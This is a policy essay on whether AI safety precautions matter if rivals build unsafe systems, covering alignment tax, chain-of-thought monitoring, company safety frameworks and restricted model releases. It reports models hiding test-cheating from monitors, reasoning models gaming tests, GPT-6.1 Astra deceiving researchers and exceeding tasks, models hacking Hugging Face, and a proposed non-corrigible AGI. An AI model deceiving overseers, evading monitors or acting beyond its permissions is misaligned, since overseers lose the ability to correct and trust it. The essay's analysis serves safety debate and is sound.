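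## The objection applied to alignment and interpretability research

The residual-risk claim counts against alignment as much as against Scientist AI. How well the other three claims apply depends on how much developers must give up to use the alignment method and on what an aligned agent can do about agents other people have built.

### The alignment tax

LessWrong's *Alignment tax* (2022) describes how much a developer might have to give up to align its system. The tax could range from zero, in which case a developer might as well align its system, to so high that alignment is impossible in practice, and it is probably somewhere in between. Wiblin estimates one such tax when he says that a guardrail would roughly double an agent's computing needs.

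According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to accept it, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups coordinate. The other is to reduce it. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) discusses two methods for reducing it: designing algorithms that are easier to align, and converting existing algorithms into aligned versions that work just as well. Scientist AI resembles the first of these methods, since Bengio wants to replace the training method instead of repairing its results.

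Both responses answer the adoption claim. Lowering a method's alignment tax can lead a rival to adopt it even if that rival would never sign an agreement, and an agreement can make rivals use a method whose tax is still high. But persuasion has to succeed with each developer separately, while a published method that lowers the tax lowers it for everyone.

This matters most when the alignment tax is a delay. Suppose alignment takes three months and the leading developer is six months ahead. It can align its system and still finish first, but a rival that skips alignment will finish an unaligned system three months later. A developer with a one-month lead would fall behind if it took the time to align its system. If research cut the delay to two weeks, a developer with either lead could align its system and stay ahead, and most of the developers close behind could accept the delay too.

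Christiano has a further reason for wanting aligned AI to be competitive. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he pointed out that if handing work to AI is far more efficient than any alternative, people who dislike the results have no good way to opt out. Getting everyone to opt out together might be very hard. This is a good argument for making agents safe and a serious objection to Scientist AI as an alternative to them.

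Customer demand will motivate some of the extra work needed to make AI safe, but probably not all of it. Christiano distinguishes alignment, which he defines as an AI trying to do what people want, from competence at doing it. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to make their systems competent. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list, he agrees that developers will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. If so, commercial pressure wouldn't force them to solve it until it was too late.

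### What alignment training costs today

Some alignment training pays for itself. Few customers, for example, would want a chatbot without the training on human ratings.

The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025) found a similar benefit, up to a point. It studied models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On programming tasks, such models sometimes cheat, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. The researchers had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read a stronger model's reasoning and look for cheating. This could work far better than monitoring only the stronger model's actions.

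They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. When this pressure was light, the agents were both more capable and better behaved, so the alignment tax was negative. When it was too strong, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but hid their intentions from the monitor.

A developer that looked only at the reasoning could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem and improved performance too. The adoption claim depends on the alignment tax of a method that still works under heavy training and on models more capable than their overseers. Developers can't infer that tax from the effects of correcting misbehaviour that a monitor can see. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide too, because LawZero found that a little fine-tuning of any kind lowers most open models' scores, so part of an apparent alignment tax may have nothing to do with alignment.

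The displacement claim weakens as the alignment tax falls, but a method with a low tax could still increase the danger, because companies would put more agents into sensitive jobs if they trusted the agents more. If a method halved the risk from each agent but companies then deployed three times as many, the total risk would rise by about half. An alignment method therefore needs to reduce the risk per agent enough to offset any extra deployment, as well as having a low tax.

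### What aligned AI could do about other people's AI

Yudkowsky's version of the defence claim applies to aligned agents as much as to predictors. He has said that everybody would still die even if the social situation improved greatly. He thinks neither a handful of cooperating projects nor a few major governments unwilling to start a nuclear war could prevent somebody else from building AGI. He therefore thinks an aligned AI must be able to carry out a pivotal act.

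Christiano disagrees with this way of thinking. In a 2022 online discussion, he said he wanted aligned AI to do many ordinary tasks about as well as unaligned AI could, including running factories, writing software and managing militaries. People using it could then expect to hold their own against a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He also wanted it to advance alignment research and to help laboratories negotiate and enforce agreements about dangerous systems.

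Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this wouldn't be enough. Even if, five years after the invention of AGI, people could align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, he thought they would still need to carry out a pivotal act immediately "or you die", because equal capability doesn't solve the problem when attackers have the advantage.

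Christiano answered that the same could be said of terrorists, who "just happen" not to have found a way to kill everyone. Attacks will become easier as technology advances, but he expects this to happen gradually. Societies can respond by protecting themselves against particular weapons, then by restricting access to them through laws and treaties, and eventually through much stronger international agreements. He accepted that this might end in a world government, but rejected the idea that such a government must come from a single act by an AI laboratory.

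Much of their disagreement is about how to measure time. Christiano thinks the better measure is how much thinking gets done. Five years sounds short for reforming international politics, but fast AI systems might do centuries' worth of thinking in that time. This helps only if the systems represent human interests well enough for their thinking to count as progress on human problems, and if governments act on the results. Governments may not get any faster.

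His reply to Yudkowsky names three ways aligned systems could reduce the danger without a pivotal act. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. Free energy means unexploited opportunities, such as unpatched computers, idle chips or easy ways to make money. A rogue system that appeared after thousands of aligned ones had been at work would find fewer of these opportunities.

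Christiano adds that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order. States would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's chances implies, though he says success would be historically unusual.

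Bensinger's point about attackers can be made more precise. Suppose defenders need $a$ times the attackers' resources to stop them. They are safe only if they control a share of the total greater than

$$\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

If $a$ is 1, careful developers need only a bare majority of the world's AI. If $a$ is 3, they need more than 75%, so four out of five equally large developers must be careful, and if $a$ is 9, all five must be. Christiano's plan therefore depends on the adoption claim being mostly false. Four careful developers might contain the remaining one even if attack were considerably easier than defence, but one careful developer with a fifth of the world's AI could not hold off the other four.

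### Openings that aligned AI might leave

Critics of Christiano's reply, including Byrnes, doubt that aligned systems would take every opportunity a rogue AGI could exploit. For example, a government might not trust even an apparently aligned AGI to secure its nuclear weapons, whereas a rogue AGI would try to break into them without permission.

Other defences would be illegal or hard to accept. The only workable protection against self-replicating machines might be defensive machines that spread through the environment, harm wildlife and cross borders. The owners of an aligned AI probably wouldn't look for a way to melt every unauthorised GPU on the planet, or use one if someone found it.

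Attack can also be easier than defence. Knocking out a power grid may be much easier than keeping it running, and an attacker can choose the target with the worst defences. Suppose there are ten independent ways to cause a catastrophe and defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each one. If an attacker tries all ten, the chance of stopping them all is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Another reply under Christiano's post concluded, as Yudkowsky would want, that if the only way to remove some opportunity is drastic and unpopular, removing it looks a lot like a pivotal act. One extreme measure Byrnes considers is a friendly but non-corrigible AGI, which would defend people but which they could not correct or shut down. An AI might be too slow to defend anyone if it had to wait for permission, but if it could act without permission and its alignment were slightly wrong, people would have no remedy.

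Another objection to relying on AI for alignment research is that the same AI would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano accepts that it could automate capability researchers' jobs as well as his own. He thinks aligned AI is still worth having as long as it speeds up good work at the same rate as dangerous work. That is reasonable if the danger comes from safety work falling behind, but less reassuring if alignment needs a fixed number of years for experiments, laws or public debate.

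The dispute depends largely on how quickly AI will improve. If one system could overtake all the others within weeks, it wouldn't matter that most of them were aligned and had been equally capable a month earlier. Christiano told Filan that he expected a gap of one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap would be only a month.

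Automated AI research is the most likely cause of such a rapid change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This makes it harder to assume a gap of several years, though it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is right about a month.

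Christiano makes a good case that aligned AI could lower the danger in many small ways, but the critics are right that some attacks may have no acceptable defence. The defence claim is therefore strongest against alignment if progress is sudden or if careful developers control only a small part of the world's AI. Scientist AI could help with two of Christiano's three methods, since a predictor can suggest experiments and estimate dangers. An aligned agent has an advantage in the third, using up free energy, because that mostly requires doing work in the world.

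### METR's judgement of Anthropic's models

All this concerns what alignment might do in the future. METR's reviews of Anthropic, one of the companies that talk most about safety, give some idea of how much protection alignment provides now.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons for thinking that misaligned behaviour by its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. It considers severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive very unlikely. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers its own safeguards only "somewhat likely" to limit the harm.

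Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

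The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Limited access is a reason to be cautious about the details, but it doesn't help Anthropic much on the main point, because a company that wants outsiders to credit its alignment work has to show them enough evidence.

METR had similarly judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the earlier models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. It also thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would miss. Models have become much more capable since then, so the argument from limited capabilities is now weaker. Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to the blog post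 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Limited capability lowers risk even when a developer is careless. If a rival's models are no more capable than Anthropic's were in July, the risk from them may also be low, even if the rival has done hardly any alignment work, unless it gives its models far more access. For now, that makes the residual-risk claim less frightening, but it also means that one company's alignment work can't yet lower the total risk by much. Both will change when models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and other developers will then need a method that works and that they can afford.

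### Interpretability as a tool that others can copy

An interpretability method used by one company protects people only from that company's models, and only if the company acts on the results. If its researchers find signs of deception in a model a week before launch, the company can retrain it, delay the launch or release the model anyway. The test may take a few days of computing, but a delay could lose the company a major customer.

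The claim that rivals won't adopt a safety tool is therefore weak, but the claim that they won't use it for safety is much stronger. A rival may gladly adopt a method that helps its engineers find faults, then ignore a warning that would delay it by three months. It might even use what it learns to build a more capable and riskier system, as Blomquist and colleagues warned.

Interpretability research has an advantage over a company's private caution, because researchers can publish a method and anyone can copy it. But many of the tools require a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and leading companies usually keep those secret. Outside researchers have therefore concentrated on models whose weights are public. Companies can run the resulting methods on their own systems, but outside researchers cannot check the results unless a company, or a government with the legal power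 to do so, gives them access.

A finding can also influence companies that never use the method that produced it. If researchers showed clearly that one leading model was planning to deceive its developers, the result would be evidence about similarly trained models, and regulators could require every company to run the same test. This is a version of Christiano's second method, demonstrating the risk, and it may be interpretability's best chance of affecting rivals. It answers the adoption claim by giving rivals more to lose if they do nothing.

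The tools would have to convince people with a strong interest in disagreeing. In 2022 Christiano wrote that researchers couldn't yet meet some standards for interpretability, though he thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about the field. Weak tools could even do harm, because a company could show a regulator that it had looked for deception and found none when its method might have missed it.

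### Readable reasoning depends on how companies train

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than examining its internal activity. It serves the same purpose as interpretability, though it isn't interpretability in the strict sense, because the chain of thought is text the model produces. A developer or outside evaluator can do it with another language model and no special theory of how neural networks work. It is useful only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing.

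A developer can spoil this by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The mistake made the model look better to anyone who judged it by its reasoning. A monitor that counted openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while getting worse at catching the rest. Yudkowsky had warned in his 2022 list that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The result also fits what Baker and colleagues saw under heavy training pressure.

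Anthropic has made similar mistakes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, reports that the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in around 8% of episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind. Redwood argues that such failures would be much more dangerous with more powerful systems, especially if AI did most of the work and people had little time to check it. The problem was prominent enough in Anthropic's August report that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gave it a section in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

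These accidents don't fit the adoption claim very well, because neither company had decided the safety practice was too burdensome. Google and Anthropic both trained on reasoning they had meant to leave alone, and they had nothing obvious to gain from it. Better checks on training runs might fix that with little effort. But if companies this large can break an undemanding rule by mistake, publishing a recommendation doesn't guarantee that others will follow it properly.

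Developers can also choose not to train directly on a model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recommend this, writing that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some of the benefits of such training to keep the reasoning informative. Google says that it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and gave the failed run as an example of why. Both the recommendation and Google's description of its current practice are weaker than a promise to continue the practice if a competitor stops.

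Companies could come under strong pressure to stop keeping their models' reasoning readable. If a competitor found that models worked faster or better when they didn't reason in readable language, every company that kept reasoning readable would be accepting slower or worse models for something its customers rarely see. The displacement claim would then apply to readable reasoning as it does to any other precaution that makes a company less competitive.

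Some AI developers have already cooperated. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. Examining four competitors' models in one exercise is closer to a shared practice than four separate company policies would be. However, this was a voluntary pilot, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part.

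Evaluators need more than access to the text, since the reasoning from Google's faulty run would have looked cleaner than the reasoning from a good one. They also need to know how the company trained the model, or they need a test that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. For example, they could plant a shortcut in a task, see whether the model takes it, and then check whether it discloses this in its reasoning. If evaluators ran the same test on every company's models, a developer that had let its model's reasoning become misleading would find that harder to hide.

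### How hard each claim hits

| Claim | Alignment | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Strong while only one developer uses the method | Strong while only one developer uses it and acts on the results |
| Displacement | Weak if the tax is low | Weak for running tests, stronger for delaying a launch because of them |
| Adoption | Depends mainly on the tax | Weak for copying the tool, strong for acting on costly warnings |
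| Defence | Strong if AI improves suddenly or attackers have a large advantage | Very strong, since inspecting one's own AI doesn't stop anyone else's |

Alignment methods are the most likely to be adopted, but this advantage is still partly hypothetical. The alignment training that companies already find profitable is not known to work on systems much more capable than today's, and METR attributed little of the low risk at Anthropic to it. If the methods that do work prove expensive, alignment will face much the same adoption problem as a costly guardrail.

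Interpretability research offers the least defence against agents built by other people. Even perfect knowledge of what Claude is computing could help stop such an agent only by helping people build better defenders or persuade governments to act. Scientist AI, as a predictor without goals, could at least help people prepare for an attack. Anyone who rejects Scientist AI because it can't stop other people's agents therefore has an even stronger reason to reject interpretability research.

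## The objection applied to a company's own precautions

A company that restricts or delays one of its own models protects people from that model but not from its competitors' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework describing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. Each company now also uses its framework to explain how less careful rivals would affect its decisions.

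### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else did, and Anthropic still stood by it in early 2025.

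In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so a developer that paused while others carried on might leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also gave Business Insider a more commercial explanation, saying that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

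The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a model show that even attackers backed by the most capable states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself plans to complete some ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and publish the results. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

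An appendix adds some promises to be careful that depend on what named others do (conditional commitments). The first three rows of the table below summarise them, and the last row follows from what Anthropic left out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
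| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | Nothing about delay |

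The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. To qualify, a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must be running at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation.

The last row is the situation people have in mind when they say others will build it anyway. Anthropic could easily end up there by default, because the second promise applies only if it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. A single secretive laboratory would be enough to release the company from that promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though any company has that freedom without a policy.

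In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the change as Anthropic no longer promising to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else released one first. This is slightly too generous, because the promise no longer holds if Anthropic merely lacks evidence that its rivals are careful, even if none of them has released anything.

Anthropic has made it harder for itself to rely on the objection without scrutiny. If the company judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it.

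### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves

OpenAI introduced its own clause in its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company may lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with that capability and without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

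The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the other developer doesn't demand much. If that developer has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy it with very few. The requirement not to increase overall risk is much stricter, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has complied.

The clause may not last. OpenAI wrote in the same document that none of its models had reached its highest risk level, "Critical", and that it expected to update the framework before one did. By August 2026 it could no longer rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity, and it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

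Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to stating the residual-risk claim outright. It says that adopting some precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is too strong for risks that come from each developer separately. In the example with five equally dangerous developers, one developer becoming safe lowered the total risk by four percentage points even though the others didn't change.

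Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account when it decides whether to release a model that people could misuse. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection against theft than it recommends if that protection matches what others apply to similar models. The company has revised its framework three times since the start of 2025. The latest revision, in April 2026, added lower warning thresholds, including for chemical and biological weapons, and applied these comparisons to them as well. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomed the new thresholds but criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. This is a particular weakness in a rule about rivals because every company has an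 interest in judging its rivals' precautions to be weak.

### When a rival's carelessness is a good excuse

All three companies reason about marginal risk, the risk that their own model adds to the risk that other models already pose. This reasoning is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

Suppose someone who wants to make a biological weapon can already get full instructions from a rival's unguarded model. A second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger, because the attacker needs them only once. Google DeepMind's comparison makes sense in this case, though a company should still check that the rival's model is as helpful as its own.

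The objection makes much less sense when the danger is that the model itself gets out of control. If a company's agent escapes and does serious damage, it doesn't help that a rival's agent might have escaped as well, because each new system is another chance for something to go wrong. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this. When it judges whether the safeguards on a released model are good enough, it considers rivals' models if the danger is misuse, but not if the danger is that the model could automate AI research or pursue goals of its own. When it judges protection against theft, it allows the comparison with rivals in both cases. But OpenAI's clause covers every category of risk the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

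Some arithmetic shows how badly the excuse can fail. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, which makes the total risk 4.9%. One becomes careless and its risk rises to 5%, so the total rises to 8.7%. The other four now relax to the same level one at a time, each citing the companies that have already done so:

| Developers at 5% | Total risk | Increase |
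|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | |
| 1 | 8.7% | 3.8 points |
| 2 | 12.4% | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 16.0% | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 19.4% | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 22.6% | 3.2 points |

The last company to relax its precautions does nearly as much damage as the first. Each company could truthfully say that its rivals together impose more risk than it does, but each would still be making the world much more dangerous. If OpenAI honestly applied its own condition about overall risk, it would not take any of these steps.

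### Two months of holding back Mythos

The discussion so far covers what companies have written. In 2026, two of them held back models they could have sold, which gives some evidence of what a company loses through restraint and whether that restraint helps its rivals.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in its hacking ability, declined to offer it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

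Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months for a model of that class, and much longer for its full hacking ability. MacRumors (2026) reported in August that Mythos was still limited to selected companies, including Apple, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them. Anthropic had gone from withholding a whole model to withholding only its most dangerous abilities, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

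Anthropic could delay for two months and still be first because it was ahead. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave in a close race.

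The wait must have cost Anthropic some sales, but the early users were also large potential customers, and a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. That kind of publicity also has drawbacks. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that Mythos's capabilities had prompted regulatory scrutiny and that the Pentagon had just reaffirmed a ban on it.

In September OpenAI also restricted its release of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, that paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days", and that the strongest hacking capabilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers. Semafor described this as an echo of Anthropic's restricted release. OpenAI's restriction was milder for ordinary customers, who had to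 wait days rather than months.

OpenAI had its own reasons for the arrangement, apart from Anthropic's example. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which under its existing framework required stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic's example probably made the arrangement easier to explain to customers, but it's hard to say whether it also changed OpenAI's behaviour.

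Rivals might also fill the gap without any safeguards, in which case holding Mythos back only postponed the danger. OpenAI warned in a cybersecurity plan in the spring of 2026 that advanced hacking capability was unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long. If that is right, a limited release can't keep the capability from attackers permanently, but it can give defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tools, and those patches will keep working after rivals have similar models. For this kind of precaution, "others will build it anyway" is a reason to patch quickly, but it doesn't make the head start useless.

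### The Astra model that OpenAI scrapped

The events that led OpenAI to slow down Astra began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. Warning signs about Astra appeared a few weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

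OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and expense caused by the company's precautions. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Many other Astra experiments had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems. It also expanded its monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

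If Bengio's guardrail doubled an agent's computing needs, as Wiblin estimated, it would add about five times as much computing as the 20% OpenAI has accepted for monitoring. OpenAI limits the extra computing by running lightweight detectors all the time and sending only suspicious cases to detectors that need more. If LawZero could run its guardrail in the same way, companies would have less reason to refuse it. But OpenAI accepted the 20% just after its own models had attacked another company, and a rival that hadn't had such a scare might refuse.

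On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

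OpenAI never released that model, but the cancellation left customers without an upgrade for perhaps one or two months. MacRumors reported on 23 November that GPT-6.2 Sol was reaching paying ChatGPT users, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month. In the meantime, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, launched in early September, and two other GPT-6 models from later that month. A rival could win business only from people who cared a lot about the difference between GPT-6 and GPT-6.1.

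OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on the model, but the decision may have been in its commercial interest. GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous partly because it didn't follow instructions, and a business that wants an agent to work unsupervised won't want one that lies about its work and opens applications without permission. The Mythos case is better evidence that a company will give up sales for safety, because Mythos was dangerous for the same reason that it was valuable.

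It is hard to tell whether any rival followed OpenAI's example, because companies seldom announce the models they abandon. In general, unilateral restraint can't influence rivals who don't see it, and those who do may not know what to copy if they don't know what the company found.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair bit of credit but argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. He has a point even if one trusts OpenAI's present staff, because a company that sets its own standards can lower them next time, and OpenAI's framework already describes one circumstance in which it might. OpenAI itself has called for collective action among developers and for government measures to pace development.

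Neither case supports a strong version of the displacement claim. Both companies held back models without any promise from their rivals, and neither stopped competing. But the delays lasted weeks or months, and both companies had other products to sell in the meantime, so a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

### "Better us than them"

Developers can also use the objection to justify building, by arguing that others would do the same work more dangerously. Wiblin attributed this view to Anthropic in the 80,000 Hours interview. Anthropic itself used a version of the argument to partly explain why it dropped its promise to pause. It says that if one developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

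This is a reasonable argument for an existing company against closing down tomorrow, since its customers and staff would mostly go to its competitors. It is a much weaker argument for starting a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and OpenAI carried on without them, so there was one more developer than before. Suppose four developers each carry a 5% risk, for a total of 18.5%, and a more careful fifth enters with a 2% risk. The total rises to 20.2%. To bring it back to 18.5%, the newcomer has to reduce the risk from each of the other four to about 4.5%, for example by taking business from them or by developing safety methods that they adopt.

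The careful company must also avoid speeding up the race, and Anthropic's record on this is awkward. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, then Anthropic brought that danger forward and can't easily say it was merely keeping up. It handled the model with some care, but nobody else had yet built one that needed the same care.

It is also unclear whether the company making this argument is safer than its competitors. METR attributed little of the low risk from Anthropic's models in July to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That doesn't show that Anthropic is no safer than its competitors. But the claim that it is safer needs evidence that outsiders can check, because staff at several companies believe the same about their own employer and they can't all be right.

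### Bengio's letter to the people inside

Bengio made a similar complaint in his open letter of 8 October 2026. He wrote that each American company believes it must win because only it will deploy the technology morally, and that the United States makes the same argument about China. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build advanced AI safely. If he is right, it matters less which of them builds it first.

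The letter asks people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. Bengio thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with slowing it, because the companies mainly want their next model to be easier to ship. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described colleagues there as almost resigned, accepting that the race was happening and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council on AI the week before, and he compares that meeting to 1946, when the United States asked the UN to put atomic weapons under international control. That plan failed within a year because neither side would be the first to leave the race.

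The letter is partly a recruitment notice. Bengio says that LawZero lacks time and people, and he invites readers to join its "own race". That gives him an interest in the outcome, though the invitation also answers people who ask what they would do instead.

The best reply starts from Bengio's concession that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. Only ten days before, OpenAI had announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. Somebody had to design those tests, believe the results and persuade the company to act on them. If the employees most worried about safety had already resigned, OpenAI might well have launched the model in October.

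A defender of the letter might answer that this only shows safety staff can stop a bad product, and that the companies will still build something more powerful next year. That is true, but stopping one dangerous agent is still worth something, and staff who leave can't block the next one from outside.

The reply is strongest for people who test models or can delay a launch, because a replacement with lower standards would make a large difference. It is weak for people whose main work is making models more capable. Their work speeds up their employer, and their worries about safety don't change the result unless they act on them. Bengio's request looks right for those people, if they have somewhere useful to go.

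### George the chemist and the stolen beans

Many of them will think leaving would be pointless because the company would hire someone else. Philosophers were discussing this excuse fifty years ago in a very similar setting.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has small children and poor health and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

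Utilitarians judge an act by its results, and the results seem to favour taking the job. George's family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams objects to how utilitarians reach this answer. They count George's deepest convictions as just one more source of satisfaction or distress, and they hold him as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thinks each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions.

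On this view, "someone else would" may outweigh George's reason to refuse, but it doesn't remove that reason. He opposed the work before he heard about the other candidate. This point is useful to an employee reading Bengio's letter, but it is less clear that it applies to Anthropic or OpenAI, because a company doesn't have convictions that it has built a life around. The case for or against a company's decision depends more on the consequences.

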